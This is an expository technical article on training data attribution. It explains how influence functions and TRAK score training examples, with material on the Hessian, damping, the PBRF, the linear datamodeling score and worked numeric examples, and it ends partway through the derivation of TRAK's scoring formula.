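# Influence functions and TRAK: the attribution score, the Hessian, and when the Fisher information can replace it

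## What a data attribution score measures

Training data attribution tries to measure how much each example in a model's training set contributed to something the trained model does. For a chosen output, an attribution method gives every training example a number, called its attribution score. Influence functions and TRAK are two such methods. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to study how single observations affect an estimate, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to modern machine learning. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name, Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel.

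One of the models Park and colleagues examined was BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question. One test example asks what genre of music the band Lindisfarne plays, and its sentence describes them as a folk-rock group, so the correct label is yes. The training example with the highest TRAK score for this test example asks what genre of music a nightclub named Junk features, and its sentence also answers the question. The training example with the lowest score asks what genre Madonna started out in. Although its sentence mentions her beginnings as a disco diva, the dataset labels it as not answering the question.

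The Lindisfarne example is the query, and the attribution question is counterfactual. If the nightclub example had been absent from the training set and nothing else had changed, would the model be less sure about Lindisfarne, and by how much? We can't answer this just from how closely the two examples resemble each other. In a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found training images of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise a test image of a 7.

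### The calculus behind the scores

A training set is a list of n examples, each usually an input with a label. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 small, a modest language model by current standards, has 124 million of them. A loss function measures how badly the model does on one example, and training is meant to minimize the average loss over the training set.

For a classifier, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The product of these probabilities over the training set, as a function of the parameters, is the likelihood. Its logarithm is the sum of the log p terms, so the parameters that minimise the average loss also maximise the likelihood.

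The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is how fast the function rises when that parameter increases slightly. The Hessian, H, is the square table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how the slopes change as the parameters move, and therefore how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Near a minimum, multiplying a small step in the parameters by H gives the resulting change in the gradient. Multiplying a change in the gradient by the inverse matrix, H⁻¹, gives the step that would produce it.

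### The formula both methods share

Apart from constant factors and some later processing, both methods compute the same kind of product:

score of training example i = −(1/n) · ∇f(query)ᵀ · C⁻¹ · ∇L(i)

Here f is the model output under study, L(i) is the loss on training example i, ∇ is the gradient, and C is the curvature matrix. The superscript T transposes the query's gradient into a row vector, so the product is a single number.

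The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The negative of ∇L(i) is the direction in which changing the parameters reduces the loss on example i fastest. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns this into a parameter change that is smaller in directions where the average loss curves steeply and larger where it is nearly flat. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the "resistance" of the other training points. Multiplying by the query's gradient then gives the change in the query's output. C is the Hessian in an influence function, and in TRAK it is a matrix built from gradients that have been randomly projected to fewer dimensions.

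These scores are first-order estimates in the weight of the training example. They measure the effect of reducing that weight very slightly, then extrapolate linearly to a weight of zero. People often call the scores second-order because the Hessian contains second derivatives, but the term is misleading about how the estimate depends on the example's weight.

A model with one parameter shows how the score can differ from the true effect of removing an example. Let θ be the parameter, let the training set be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and let the loss on a number x be ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, 3. Let the output be θ itself. The second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere, so the Hessian is 1. For the training example 6, the slope of the loss is 3 − 6 = −3, and the score is −(1/4) × (−3) = 0.75. Refitting without the 6 gives θ = 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3, so the true effect of the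 6 is 3 − 2 = 1. The score is a quarter too low even though the curvature is exact, because the score extrapolates along a straight line. In this model the score is always (n − 1)/n of the true effect, so with 50,000 examples the gap would be 0.002% of the true effect.

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) gives an estimate that is second-order in the weights by adding the next term of the expansion. With n training examples, that term is of order 1/n² for a single example and hardly matters. For a group of m examples it is of order m²/n², which is not small when the group is a sizeable part of the data.

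### Which way the sign points

From here on, a score estimates the output with the example minus the output without it, so a positive score means that the example raised the output. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) defines influence the same way, but many papers do not, and a reader who compares scores across papers can easily get the sign wrong.

The sign of an attribution score depends on which change it describes and which output it measures. Some papers report the effect of removing the example, others the effect of giving it more weight. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses removal and notes in a footnote that this flips the sign relative to Koh and Liang. The output matters because a helpful example lowers the loss on the query but raises the margin, log(p/(1 − p)), which TRAK uses as the output for classifiers.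 *CUPID* (2025), which applies influence functions to the training data of robots, subtracts performance with the example from performance without it.

| Work | Change described | Output | Sign if the example helps the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | More weight | Loss | Negative |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | Removal | Loss | Positive |
| TRAK | With minus without | Margin | Positive |
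| *CUPID* | Removal | Performance | Negative |

Sign errors also appear in standard references. When Park and colleagues introduce influence functions as an example, they describe the effect of upweighting a training point but give the formula with the sign for removing it.

Loss and margin also differ in scale. When p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the loss falls by about 0.095, while the margin rises by 2.4. The loss equals log(1 + e^(−margin)), so a higher margin on a query always means a lower loss, but attribution scores for the two are in different units.

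### Checking a score by retraining

The score estimates the leave-one-out effect, which is the model's output after training on all the data minus its output after retraining without example i. When training is simple, actually retraining the model is a good way to test the score. For a logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang took the 500 training points with the largest estimated influence on one test image and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

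With neural networks, the test takes a lot of computation and its results are noisy. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different models, and removing one example among thousands may change an output less than changing the random seed does. Averaging over many runs reduces this noise. *LoRIF* (2026) does this for GPT-2 small with a training set of only 1,024 text sequences. It reports using 50 seeds, each with one model trained on the full set and 50 models that each lack one sequence, so measuring 50 examples took 2,550 training runs. Covering all 1,024 would take more than 51,000. In online reinforcement learning, where a model trains on data from its own attempts, *RL-IF* (2026) describes the signal from single examples as extremely weak relative to the noise and also turns to groups of examples.

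Removing a group of training examples changes a model's output more than removing a single one. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) studied CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images was enough to make the model's answer wrong. They also proposed predicting a model's output using only the list of examples it was trained on. Park and colleagues turned that idea into the linear datamodeling score (LDS), now the standard test of attribution methods.

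1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training set, each half its size.
2. Train five models on each subset with different random seeds, and average their outputs on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the 100 sums and the 100 averaged outputs. It is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order, near 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
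5. Repeat for other queries (they used 2,000) and average.

That takes 500 models, but every one of them tests half of the training examples at once and serves all the queries.

We can work through the one-parameter model above by hand. The training examples 1, 2, 3 and 6 have scores of −0.5, −0.25, 0 and 0.75. Retraining on two of the examples gives their mean. The last column shows what happens if a faulty method gives the example 3 a score of 1 instead of 0.

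| Subset | Output after retraining | Sum of scores | Sum with the faulty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 6 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 6 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

The correct scores put the four subsets in the right order, so the LDS is 1. The faulty score swaps the two middle subsets. With m subsets and no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6D/(m(m² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here D is 2, so one faulty score out of four lowers the LDS to 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes the same risk at full scale, where a single outlying score can spoil the sum for every subset that contains that training example.

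Predictions can have the wrong size even when the LDS is perfect. The retrained output rises by 3 from the first row to the last, while the sum of the correct scores rises by 1.5. This factor of two does not affect the rank correlation, which, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions. Constant factors such as 1/n therefore do not affect the LDS either, but reversing the sign of the scores changes an LDS of 0.4 to −0.4.

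Random seeds still affect the LDS. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured the ratio of the variance in outputs between seeds to the variance between subsets. For the median query, this ratio was 3.43 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 on the question-answering task from the Lindisfarne example and 0.39 on a language modelling task. If λ is this ratio and R is the number of seeds per subset, seed noise divides the Pearson correlation by √(1 + λ/R) and weakens the rank correlation in much the same way. With the usual five seeds, a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.77 on a typical CIFAR-10 query, compared with 0.98 on the question-answering task. LDS values from different datasets are therefore not comparable unless they have been corrected for seed noise.

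### The assumption that effects add up

Step 3 of the procedure predicts a group's effect by adding its members' scores. Influence functions need no extra assumption for this, because a first-order estimate in the example weights is always additive. But the additivity comes from the approximation, and Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) stress in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that the effects of real retraining need not be additive. Suppose the training set contained the nightclub question twice. The leave-one-out effect of each copy would be close to zero, because the other copy would remain. The sum of the two effects would also be close to zero, but deleting both copies might well change the verdict on Lindisfarne.

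How much this matters depends on the groups. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) deliberately tested hard cases by training logistic regressions on five datasets and removing groups of similar examples, up to a quarter of the data at a time. The summed influences were often far too small, but they ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The paper also gives counterexamples showing that such a ranking isn't guaranteed. For neural networks, Basu and colleagues found that neither the plain sum nor their own second-order correction gave good estimates across different groups.

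The LDS is an easier test because its subsets are random and all the same size. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fitted additive scores directly to the outputs. On new random halves, the correlation between the predicted and true outputs was above 0.99. Good additive scores therefore exist for this kind of test, at least on CIFAR-10. When an influence function or TRAK gets a low LDS there, inaccurate scores and retraining noise are more likely causes than the assumption that scores can be added.

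## How influence functions use the Hessian

Calculus gives the score in an influence function without any retraining. The derivation is short, but it rests on assumptions that neural networks break.

### Deriving the score

Let R(θ) be the average training loss and θ̂ the parameters that minimise it.

1. Give example i some extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε·L(i, θ). Call the minimising parameters θ(ε). With ε = 0 they are θ̂. With ε = −1/n the extra weight cancels the example's share of the average, so θ(−1/n) is the model trained without it.
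2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ(ε)) + ε·∇L(i, θ(ε)) = 0. This is the stationarity condition.
3. Differentiate the condition with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The result is H·θ′(0) + ∇L(i) = 0, where θ′(0) is the rate at which the parameters move as the weight grows.
4. Solve for that rate: θ′(0) = −H⁻¹∇L(i).
5. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate ∇f(query)ᵀθ′(0). Including the example adds 1/n to its weight, so the score is −(1/n)·∇f(query)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(i).

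Step 2 assumes that training has reached a minimum. Steps 3 and 4 need a loss with second derivatives and a Hessian with an inverse. If these conditions hold, the implicit function theorem guarantees that θ(ε) is a single smooth path near ε = 0. Koh and Liang also assume that the loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction everywhere and so has at most one minimum. Without this assumption, the path still exists near θ̂, but a model retrained from scratch may end up in a minimum that isn't on the path.

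Fitting the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with the loss ½(θ − x)² as before, shows why the score falls short of the true effect. The mean is 4, the gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1. By the formula, including the 10 raises the mean by 6/5 = 1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true effect is 1.5. The fitted mean as a function of ε is θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε). Its slope is 6 at ε = 0 but about 9.4 at ε = −1/5, where the 10 is fully removed. The slope steepens because removing the 10 also removes the curvature it contributed. Using the curvature of the remaining data, 0.8, in place of 1 would give exactly 1.2/0.8 = 1.5.

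The smoothness assumption can fail as well. A support vector machine is a classifier trained on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary. The graph of this loss is two straight lines that meet at a corner, so the second derivative is zero on both sides and does not depend on how close an example is to the corner. The influence scores that Koh and Liang computed for such a model were far too large. They then kept the hinge loss for training but computed the scores with a smooth approximation of it. The correlation with the true effects of retraining was 0.95.

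### What the inverse Hessian does

Suppose a model has two parameters and H is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1, so the loss curves steeply along the first parameter and is nearly flat along the second. The query's gradient is (1, 1). Training example A has gradient (3, 0), and training example B has gradient (0, 1).

The plain dot products with the query's gradient are 3 for A and 1 for B, so A looks three times as important. Multiplying by H⁻¹ first, which divides the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, gives 0.3 for A and 10 for B, so B is now about 33 times as important.

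This happens because each parameter moves until the gradients on it balance. If A gains weight ε, it adds a gradient of 3ε on the first parameter. Moving that parameter by a distance x produces an opposing gradient of 10x from the whole training set, so the parameter stops at x = 0.3ε. Giving B the same extra weight adds a gradient of only ε on the second parameter, but the opposing gradient there is just 0.1x, so the parameter moves 10ε. Unlike the first parameter, which many examples constrain, the second is barely constrained, so a single example can determine its value.

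H⁻¹ also let influence functions find the training images of 7s that made Koh and Liang's digit classifier worse at recognising a 7. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 would therefore appear to help the model recognise a 7.

### From regression to neural networks

Statisticians worked out these ideas for much smaller models. Jaeckel described a closely related method, the infinitesimal jackknife, in 1972, and Hampel published *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* in 1974. Cook and Weisberg developed the approach for finding influential observations in regression, notably in their 1982 book *Residuals and Influence in Regression*. One of their earlier experiments had 24 data points and 10 parameters.

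Koh and Liang's logistic regression on handwritten digits had 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters, and it met the assumptions. Predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a harder test, they trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the same digits. After 500,000 steps it had still not converged, and its Hessian was not positive definite, meaning that the loss did not curve upwards in every direction. They removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn and continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. This was encouraging, but the network was tiny, and the test left out the great majority of training images, whose effects are small.

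### Solving without building the matrix

The Hessian of GPT-2 small would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries and take up about 60 petabytes at four bytes per entry. Computing the score requires only the vector s = H⁻¹∇f(query), called an inverse-Hessian-vector product, and not the full matrix. Because H is symmetric, the same s can be used for every training example, so an implementation can solve for s once per query and then take its dot product with each training gradient.

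Multiplying H by a vector v takes much less computation than building H. An algorithm Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes Hv in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. Two common solvers compute H⁻¹v by repeating such products.

Conjugate gradient computes H⁻¹v by finding the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt. The gradient of this expression is Ht − v, which is zero when t = H⁻¹v. Each step requires a pass through the whole training set. In exact arithmetic, the method needs at most as many steps as there are parameters, but in practice people stop much sooner. H must be positive definite, because otherwise the expression may have no minimum.

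Agarwal and colleagues introduced LiSSA, the Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, in a 2016 paper. It repeats the update t ← t − α(Ht − v), where α is a small step size. Each step can estimate H from one randomly chosen example or a small batch. Koh and Liang found LiSSA significantly faster than conjugate gradient. For the logistic regression, they averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps, which used fewer single-example Hessian-vector products than there were training images.

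LiSSA converges slowly in flat directions. In the two-parameter model, let v be the query's gradient (1, 1), so that the correct answer is (0.1, 10), and start from zero with α = 0.05. The error in the first coordinate halves at every step, but the error in the second shrinks by only 0.5%. After 100 steps, the first coordinate is correct, but the second is 3.9 instead of 10. Getting the second within 1% takes 919 steps. Stopping at 100 would underestimate B by more than half.

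*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* shows that stopping the solver after J steps has roughly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to every curvature. Low-curvature directions also mattered in its experiments. For networks trained on images of digits and clothing, the LDS kept rising as the solver made progress in those directions, well after the high-curvature ones had settled.

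### Why the matrix needs damping

A large network usually has more parameters than training examples, so its parameters can move in some directions without changing any training prediction. The curvature along those directions can be zero, in which case H has no inverse. Curvature can also be negative if training did not end at a minimum. In the two-parameter model, changing the curvature of 0.1 to −0.1 would change B's value from 10 to −10, even though B's gradient stays the same.

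Damping replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. This adds λ to the curvature in every direction. If λ is larger than the size of the most negative curvature, H + λI has an inverse, and that inverse doesn't flip any signs. The table shows how damping affects the two training examples when H has its original entries of 10 and 0.1.

| λ | A | B |
|---|---|---|
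| 0 | 0.30 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.099 |

A little damping barely changes the steep direction's contribution to the score but sharply reduces the flat direction's. The choice of λ can therefore change which training example ranks first. Once λ exceeds 4.85, A ranks above B, as it did with plain dot products. In the limit of heavy damping, the ranking is the same as the dot-product ranking.

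Damping also penalises moving the parameters away from θ̂, because adding λI to H is equivalent to adding (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² to the objective in step 1 of the derivation. Weight decay looks similar, but it penalises large parameters during training, so it affects the retrained model as well as the score.

### The dispute over fragility

Damping makes the score computable, but it doesn't guarantee that the score will match the effect of retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested this in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, using networks of increasing size. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, the network was small enough to compute H exactly. With weight decay, the rank correlation between the scores and the effects of retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay, H was singular, and the correlation fell to 0.508 even with damping. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered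 the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

The correlation was mostly lower for larger networks. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, it was 0.87 for a small convolutional network and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, it stayed below 0.15 for both test images examined. One exception was VGG13 on CIFAR-10, where the correlation was 0.73 without weight decay and 0.63 with it.

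The ImageNet result is hard to interpret because the retraining was itself unreliable. Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs, or passes through the data, without removing any images. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss by that much.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, reran the Iris experiments 50 times each and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the earlier trend to a lack of repetition, and they raise two objections to the way people test influence functions:

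- Rank correlation can hide large errors. They show two networks that both score about 0.85, one with accurate predictions and one whose predicted changes are far from the true ones.
- Most tests save time by continuing from the trained parameters instead of starting again. On the digits, the test loss jumped about during this extra training, which suggests that the model had left its original minimum.

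These objections weaken the case that width and depth are to blame on Iris, but they don't show that the scores work for large networks. In Epifano and colleagues' experiments on digits and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell sharply as the number of parameters grew, and only the smallest network had a significant correlation. The objection about rank correlation also counts against the scores, because it means that a good result may be less impressive than it looks.

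### What the damped score estimates

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) accept that scores and retraining disagree, but argue that the scores accurately estimate a different quantity. They start with a model retrained from scratch without the example and change one thing at a time until they arrive at the influence estimate. At each stage they measure how far the model's outputs on the training data move. The table gives these distances for a network trained on images of clothing and for a small language model.

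| Source of the difference | Change made at this stage | Clothing images | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Retrain from the trained parameters, not from scratch | 2.97 | 57.9 |
| Proximity | Add the damping penalty | 0.39 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence | Stop rewarding further progress on the training data | 0.41 | 61.7 |
| Linearization | Extrapolate along a straight line | 0.00 | 5.0 |
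| Solver | Use LiSSA's approximate answer | 0.01 | 3.3 |

For logistic regression, all five distances were zero to three decimal places. In the neural networks, the top three rows accounted for most of the disagreement. Bae and colleagues call these gaps instead of errors because each one comes from answering a different question. The non-convergence gap is the easiest to see in a small example. Suppose training on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 stops early, at θ = 3. Continuing without the 10 takes θ to 2.5, so the 10 appears to have raised the result by only 0.5. But continuing with all five numbers would have taken θ to 4, so the comparison mixes the effect of the 10 with the effect of finishing training.

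The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) removes this mixture. Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped. For each weight ε, the PBRF gives the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ(θ) + ε·L(i, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where Dⱼ(θ) measures how far the model's output on training example j has moved from its output at θˢ. Let y be the new output, yˢ the old one and ℓ the loss as a function of the output. Then Dⱼ is the Bregman divergence, ℓ(y) − ℓ(yˢ) − ∇ℓ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ), which is the gap between the loss and its tangent at the old output. If ℓ is convex, this is never negative, and it is zero when the output hasn't moved. For the squared error ½(y − x)² it is simply ½(y − yˢ)², and the training target x drops out.

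Setting ε to −1/n gives a model that does worse on example i while its parameters and other predictions stay close to where they were. In the small example, without damping, the PBRF moves θ from 3 to 1.25, so the effect of the 10 is 1.75. The influence score of 7/5 = 1.4 is lower for the same reason as before, but it is much closer to 1.75 than to the 0.5 from further training.

With ε = 0, the parameters θˢ minimise this objective even if training was unfinished. The same derivation therefore applies, with H replaced by G + λI. Here G is the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that remains if we treat the model's outputs as linear in its parameters. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the result as the exact influence for the PBRF. The derivative is exact, but extrapolating from it to full removal still introduces an error.

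In experiments, the damped scores matched the PBRF much better than they matched retraining. Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training images of digits, one at a time, and compared the resulting changes in test loss with the scores. For a ResNet-20 network, the rank correlation with the scores was −0.06 for retraining from scratch, 0.09 for retraining from the trained parameters and 0.76 for the PBRF. For AlexNet, the three correlations were −0.08, 0.58 and 0.99. The lowest correlation with the PBRF was 0.52, for LeNet.

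Later work has adopted this interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which applied the method to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, treats the PBRF as the quantity to estimate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a response to the original formula's poor performance.

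The PBRF may be a good enough target for finding mislabelled examples, because a model usually has to change in an unusual direction to fit a wrong label. It is a poorer substitute for retraining when someone wants to know how the model would have turned out without a publisher's books in its training set. Agreement with the PBRF shows that the linear extrapolation and the solver work, but not that the PBRF is close to retraining, and in these experiments the two were often far apart.

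### Influence on a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend the original question, how removing an example changes the trained model, by comparing distributions of models instead of single models. Because training is random, a training set determines a distribution over possible models, and each run draws one model from it. The influence of an example is the difference between the distribution with the example and the distribution without it. Fixing the random seed doesn't isolate the example's effect in a single pair of runs, because removing one example can shift which examples share a batch for the rest of training, and small early differences can lead to a quite different final model.

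They connect influence functions to this definition through unrolled differentiation, which tracks the effect of an example's weight through every training step. Let r be the change in the parameters per unit of weight removed from example i. On average over batches, and up to a constant factor, a training step with step size η updates r to r − η(Hr − ∇L(i)). This is LiSSA's update with ∇L(i) as v. If H stabilizes as training nears a minimum, r converges to a value satisfying Hr = ∇L(i), which is also the influence function's result.

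Their theorem makes this precise for training runs that converge to a local minimum with suitably shrinking step sizes, without assuming a convex loss. The loss may have flat directions, but the remaining curvatures must be bounded away from zero, the example's gradient must have no component along the flat directions, and training must converge quickly enough near the minimum. Then r converges to H⁺∇L(i), plus a possible component along the flat directions that the formula doesn't capture. H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Hessian, which inverts the non-zero curvatures and leaves the zero ones at zero. If training instead approaches a saddle point, where the loss curves down in some directions, r is expected to diverge. In a small regression task on the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 90% late in training, and the component that the formula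 misses made almost no difference to the output.

The theorem describes the limit of very long training, and real runs stop well short of that limit. It still explains why a formula derived for convex problems might be useful for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Shifting a model's parameters by (1/n)·H⁺∇L(i) gives approximately a sample from the distribution of models trained without example i, though the result may be very different from the model that one particular rerun would produce.

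It also suggests that leave-one-out tests may fail mainly because of noise between random seeds rather than errors in the scores. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found almost no correlation between predicted and actual effects in individual runs, but a clear one after averaging over seeds. They predicted the effects with unrolled differentiation, so the result supports influence functions only as far as the two methods agree.

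Bae and colleagues retrained only once for each removed example, so the same noise could explain part of their near-zero correlations for retraining from scratch. The scores do carry information about real retraining as well as the PBRF, although they miss a good deal. With accurate solvers, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* reports an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and the LDS uses models trained from scratch.

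Averaging scores over seeds also helps in practice. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to delete in order to improve a classifier. Accuracy rose more when they averaged the scores over ten models than when they used scores from only the model being retrained.

In a one-dimensional regression, removing one training point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from one training run to another. The standard LDS compares average outputs, so finding such a point doesn't raise a method's score.

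## How TRAK computes its score

An influence function applies calculus directly to the trained network. TRAK first replaces the network with a logistic regression, a much simpler model whose leave-one-out effects statisticians have long been able to estimate quickly and fairly accurately.

### One Newton step in logistic regression

In two-class logistic regression, an example with input vector x has margin θᵀx, and the probability of its correct class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵀx)). We reverse the sign of every input in the second class so that this holds for both classes. The loss on example i is then log(1 + e^(−θᵀxᵢ)). Its gradient with respect to θ is −(1 − pᵢ)xᵢ, and its Hessian is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ.

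Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and let R be the diagonal matrix of the weights pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The Hessian of the total training loss, nH, equals XᵀRX. A weight peaks at 0.25 when pᵢ is 0.5 and falls to 0.0099 when pᵢ is 0.99, so examples the model is unsure about supply most of the curvature.

Newton's method minimises a function by approximating it with a quadratic, jumping to the minimum of the quadratic and repeating. Each jump subtracts the inverse Hessian times the gradient. Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, used a single jump from the fitted parameters to estimate the effect of removing an example, which avoids refitting the model. The derivation takes four steps:

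1. At the fitted parameters θ̂, the gradients of all n losses sum to zero. Without example i, they sum to (1 − pᵢ)xᵢ.
2. The Hessian of the remaining losses is XᵀRX − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ. The Newton step subtracts the inverse of this matrix, times (1 − pᵢ)xᵢ, from θ̂.
3. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind. With it, the step becomes (XᵀRX)⁻¹xᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢᵀ(XᵀRX)⁻¹xᵢ.
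4. The dot product with the query's input x gives the change in the query's margin.

score of training example i = xᵀ(XᵀRX)⁻¹xᵢ · (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

Without the denominator, this formula is the influence-function score for the same model. hᵢ is the example's leverage, the fraction of the curvature it contributes along the direction in which it moves the parameters. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of parameters. Dividing by 1 − hᵢ corrects for the curvature lost when the example is removed. In the earlier example of the mean of five numbers, each leverage was 1/5, so we divided by 0.8.

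One Newton step is exact for a quadratic loss but only approximate for the logistic loss. Suppose a logistic regression has a constant input of 1 and ten training examples, eight labelled yes and two labelled no. The best θ is log(8/2) = 1.386, which gives yes a probability of 0.8. Every weight is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so XᵀRX is 1.6 and every leverage is 0.1. The table shows the effect of one training example on the margin of a query labelled yes.

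| Training example | True effect | One Newton step | Without the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes | 0.134 | 0.139 | 0.125 |
| A no | −0.693 | −0.556 | −0.500 |

The no example's score is four times the yes example's because the model gives its label a probability of only 0.2, so 1 − p is 0.8 instead of 0.2. The Newton step is about 4% too large for the yes example and 20% too small for the no example. According to *Influence Measures for GLM Logit*, a guide to the statistics package statsmodels, one-step estimates are usually accurate for small changes and too small for large ones, but they still show clearly which observations are influential.

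Park and colleagues give the formula for labels of +1 and −1 without reversing the sign of any inputs. Read literally, the formula has the wrong sign for training examples labelled −1. The multi-class version of TRAK doesn't have this problem because every label is +1.

### Why the margin gives a single logistic loss

A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes doesn't look much like a logistic regression with two. One way to bridge the gap is to split the task into two-class problems, but a task with c classes needs about c² of them, which is a million for ImageNet. Park and colleagues use the margin of the correct class, f, instead. Since p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), the usual loss is

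−log p = log(1 + e^(−f))

This is the loss of a logistic regression in which f is the margin and every label is +1. For example, if a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the margin is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. Both −log 0.7 and log(1 + e^(−0.847)) equal 0.357. The identity is exact, but it requires a correct label for both the query and the training examples.

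The first of TRAK's five steps is to linearize the margin around the trained parameters. With g = ∇f(θ̂), it replaces f(θ) with

f(θ̂) + gᵀ(θ − θ̂)

This is linear in θ, as in logistic regression, with the gradient g in place of the input vector. The constant term, f(θ̂) − gᵀθ̂, differs between examples but doesn't depend on θ. It therefore affects the Newton step only through p, which TRAK takes directly from the network.

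At θ̂, the network and its linearized version have the same outputs and output gradients. If the total training gradient is zero there, θ̂ minimises the linearized model's loss, because that loss is convex. The two models differ once we remove an example and let the parameters move, because only the network's output gradients change with the parameters.

The choice of output determines how much of the model this step linearizes. Park and colleagues argue against linearizing the loss itself because it is a strongly curved function of the margin. If nothing is linearized, the Newton step must account for all the curvature in the network, which is essentially what a Hessian-based influence function does. Linearizing the margin is a middle option, although the margin isn't perfectly linear even in simple models. With three or more classes, 1 − p is a sum of several exponentials, so the margin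 is nonlinear even if each class's output is linear in the parameters.

For other kinds of model, Park and colleagues add margins together. CLIP, which matches images with captions, has one margin for choosing the right caption and one for choosing the right image. A language model that fills in hidden tokens has one margin for each token. Adding margins makes the reduction to logistic regression inexact, because the sum of two logistic losses differs from the logistic loss of the summed margin. If both margins are zero, the two losses add up to 1.39, but the logistic loss of their sum is 0.69.

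### From gradients to scores

The linearized model has as many inputs as the network has parameters, so XᵀRX would be far too large to invert. In its second step, TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix P with k columns, where k is much smaller than the number of parameters:

φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z)

Random projection approximately preserves the dot products between gradients. If we train the linearized model by gradient descent with very small steps, its outputs depend on the gradients only through these dot products, so projection should barely change them during training. The dot products form the empirical neural tangent kernel. The "after kernel" in TRAK's name is this kernel computed after training.

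The third step applies the Newton formula to the projected gradients, but without R and without the leverage denominator. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the projected training gradients φᵢ. Then

score of training example i = φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

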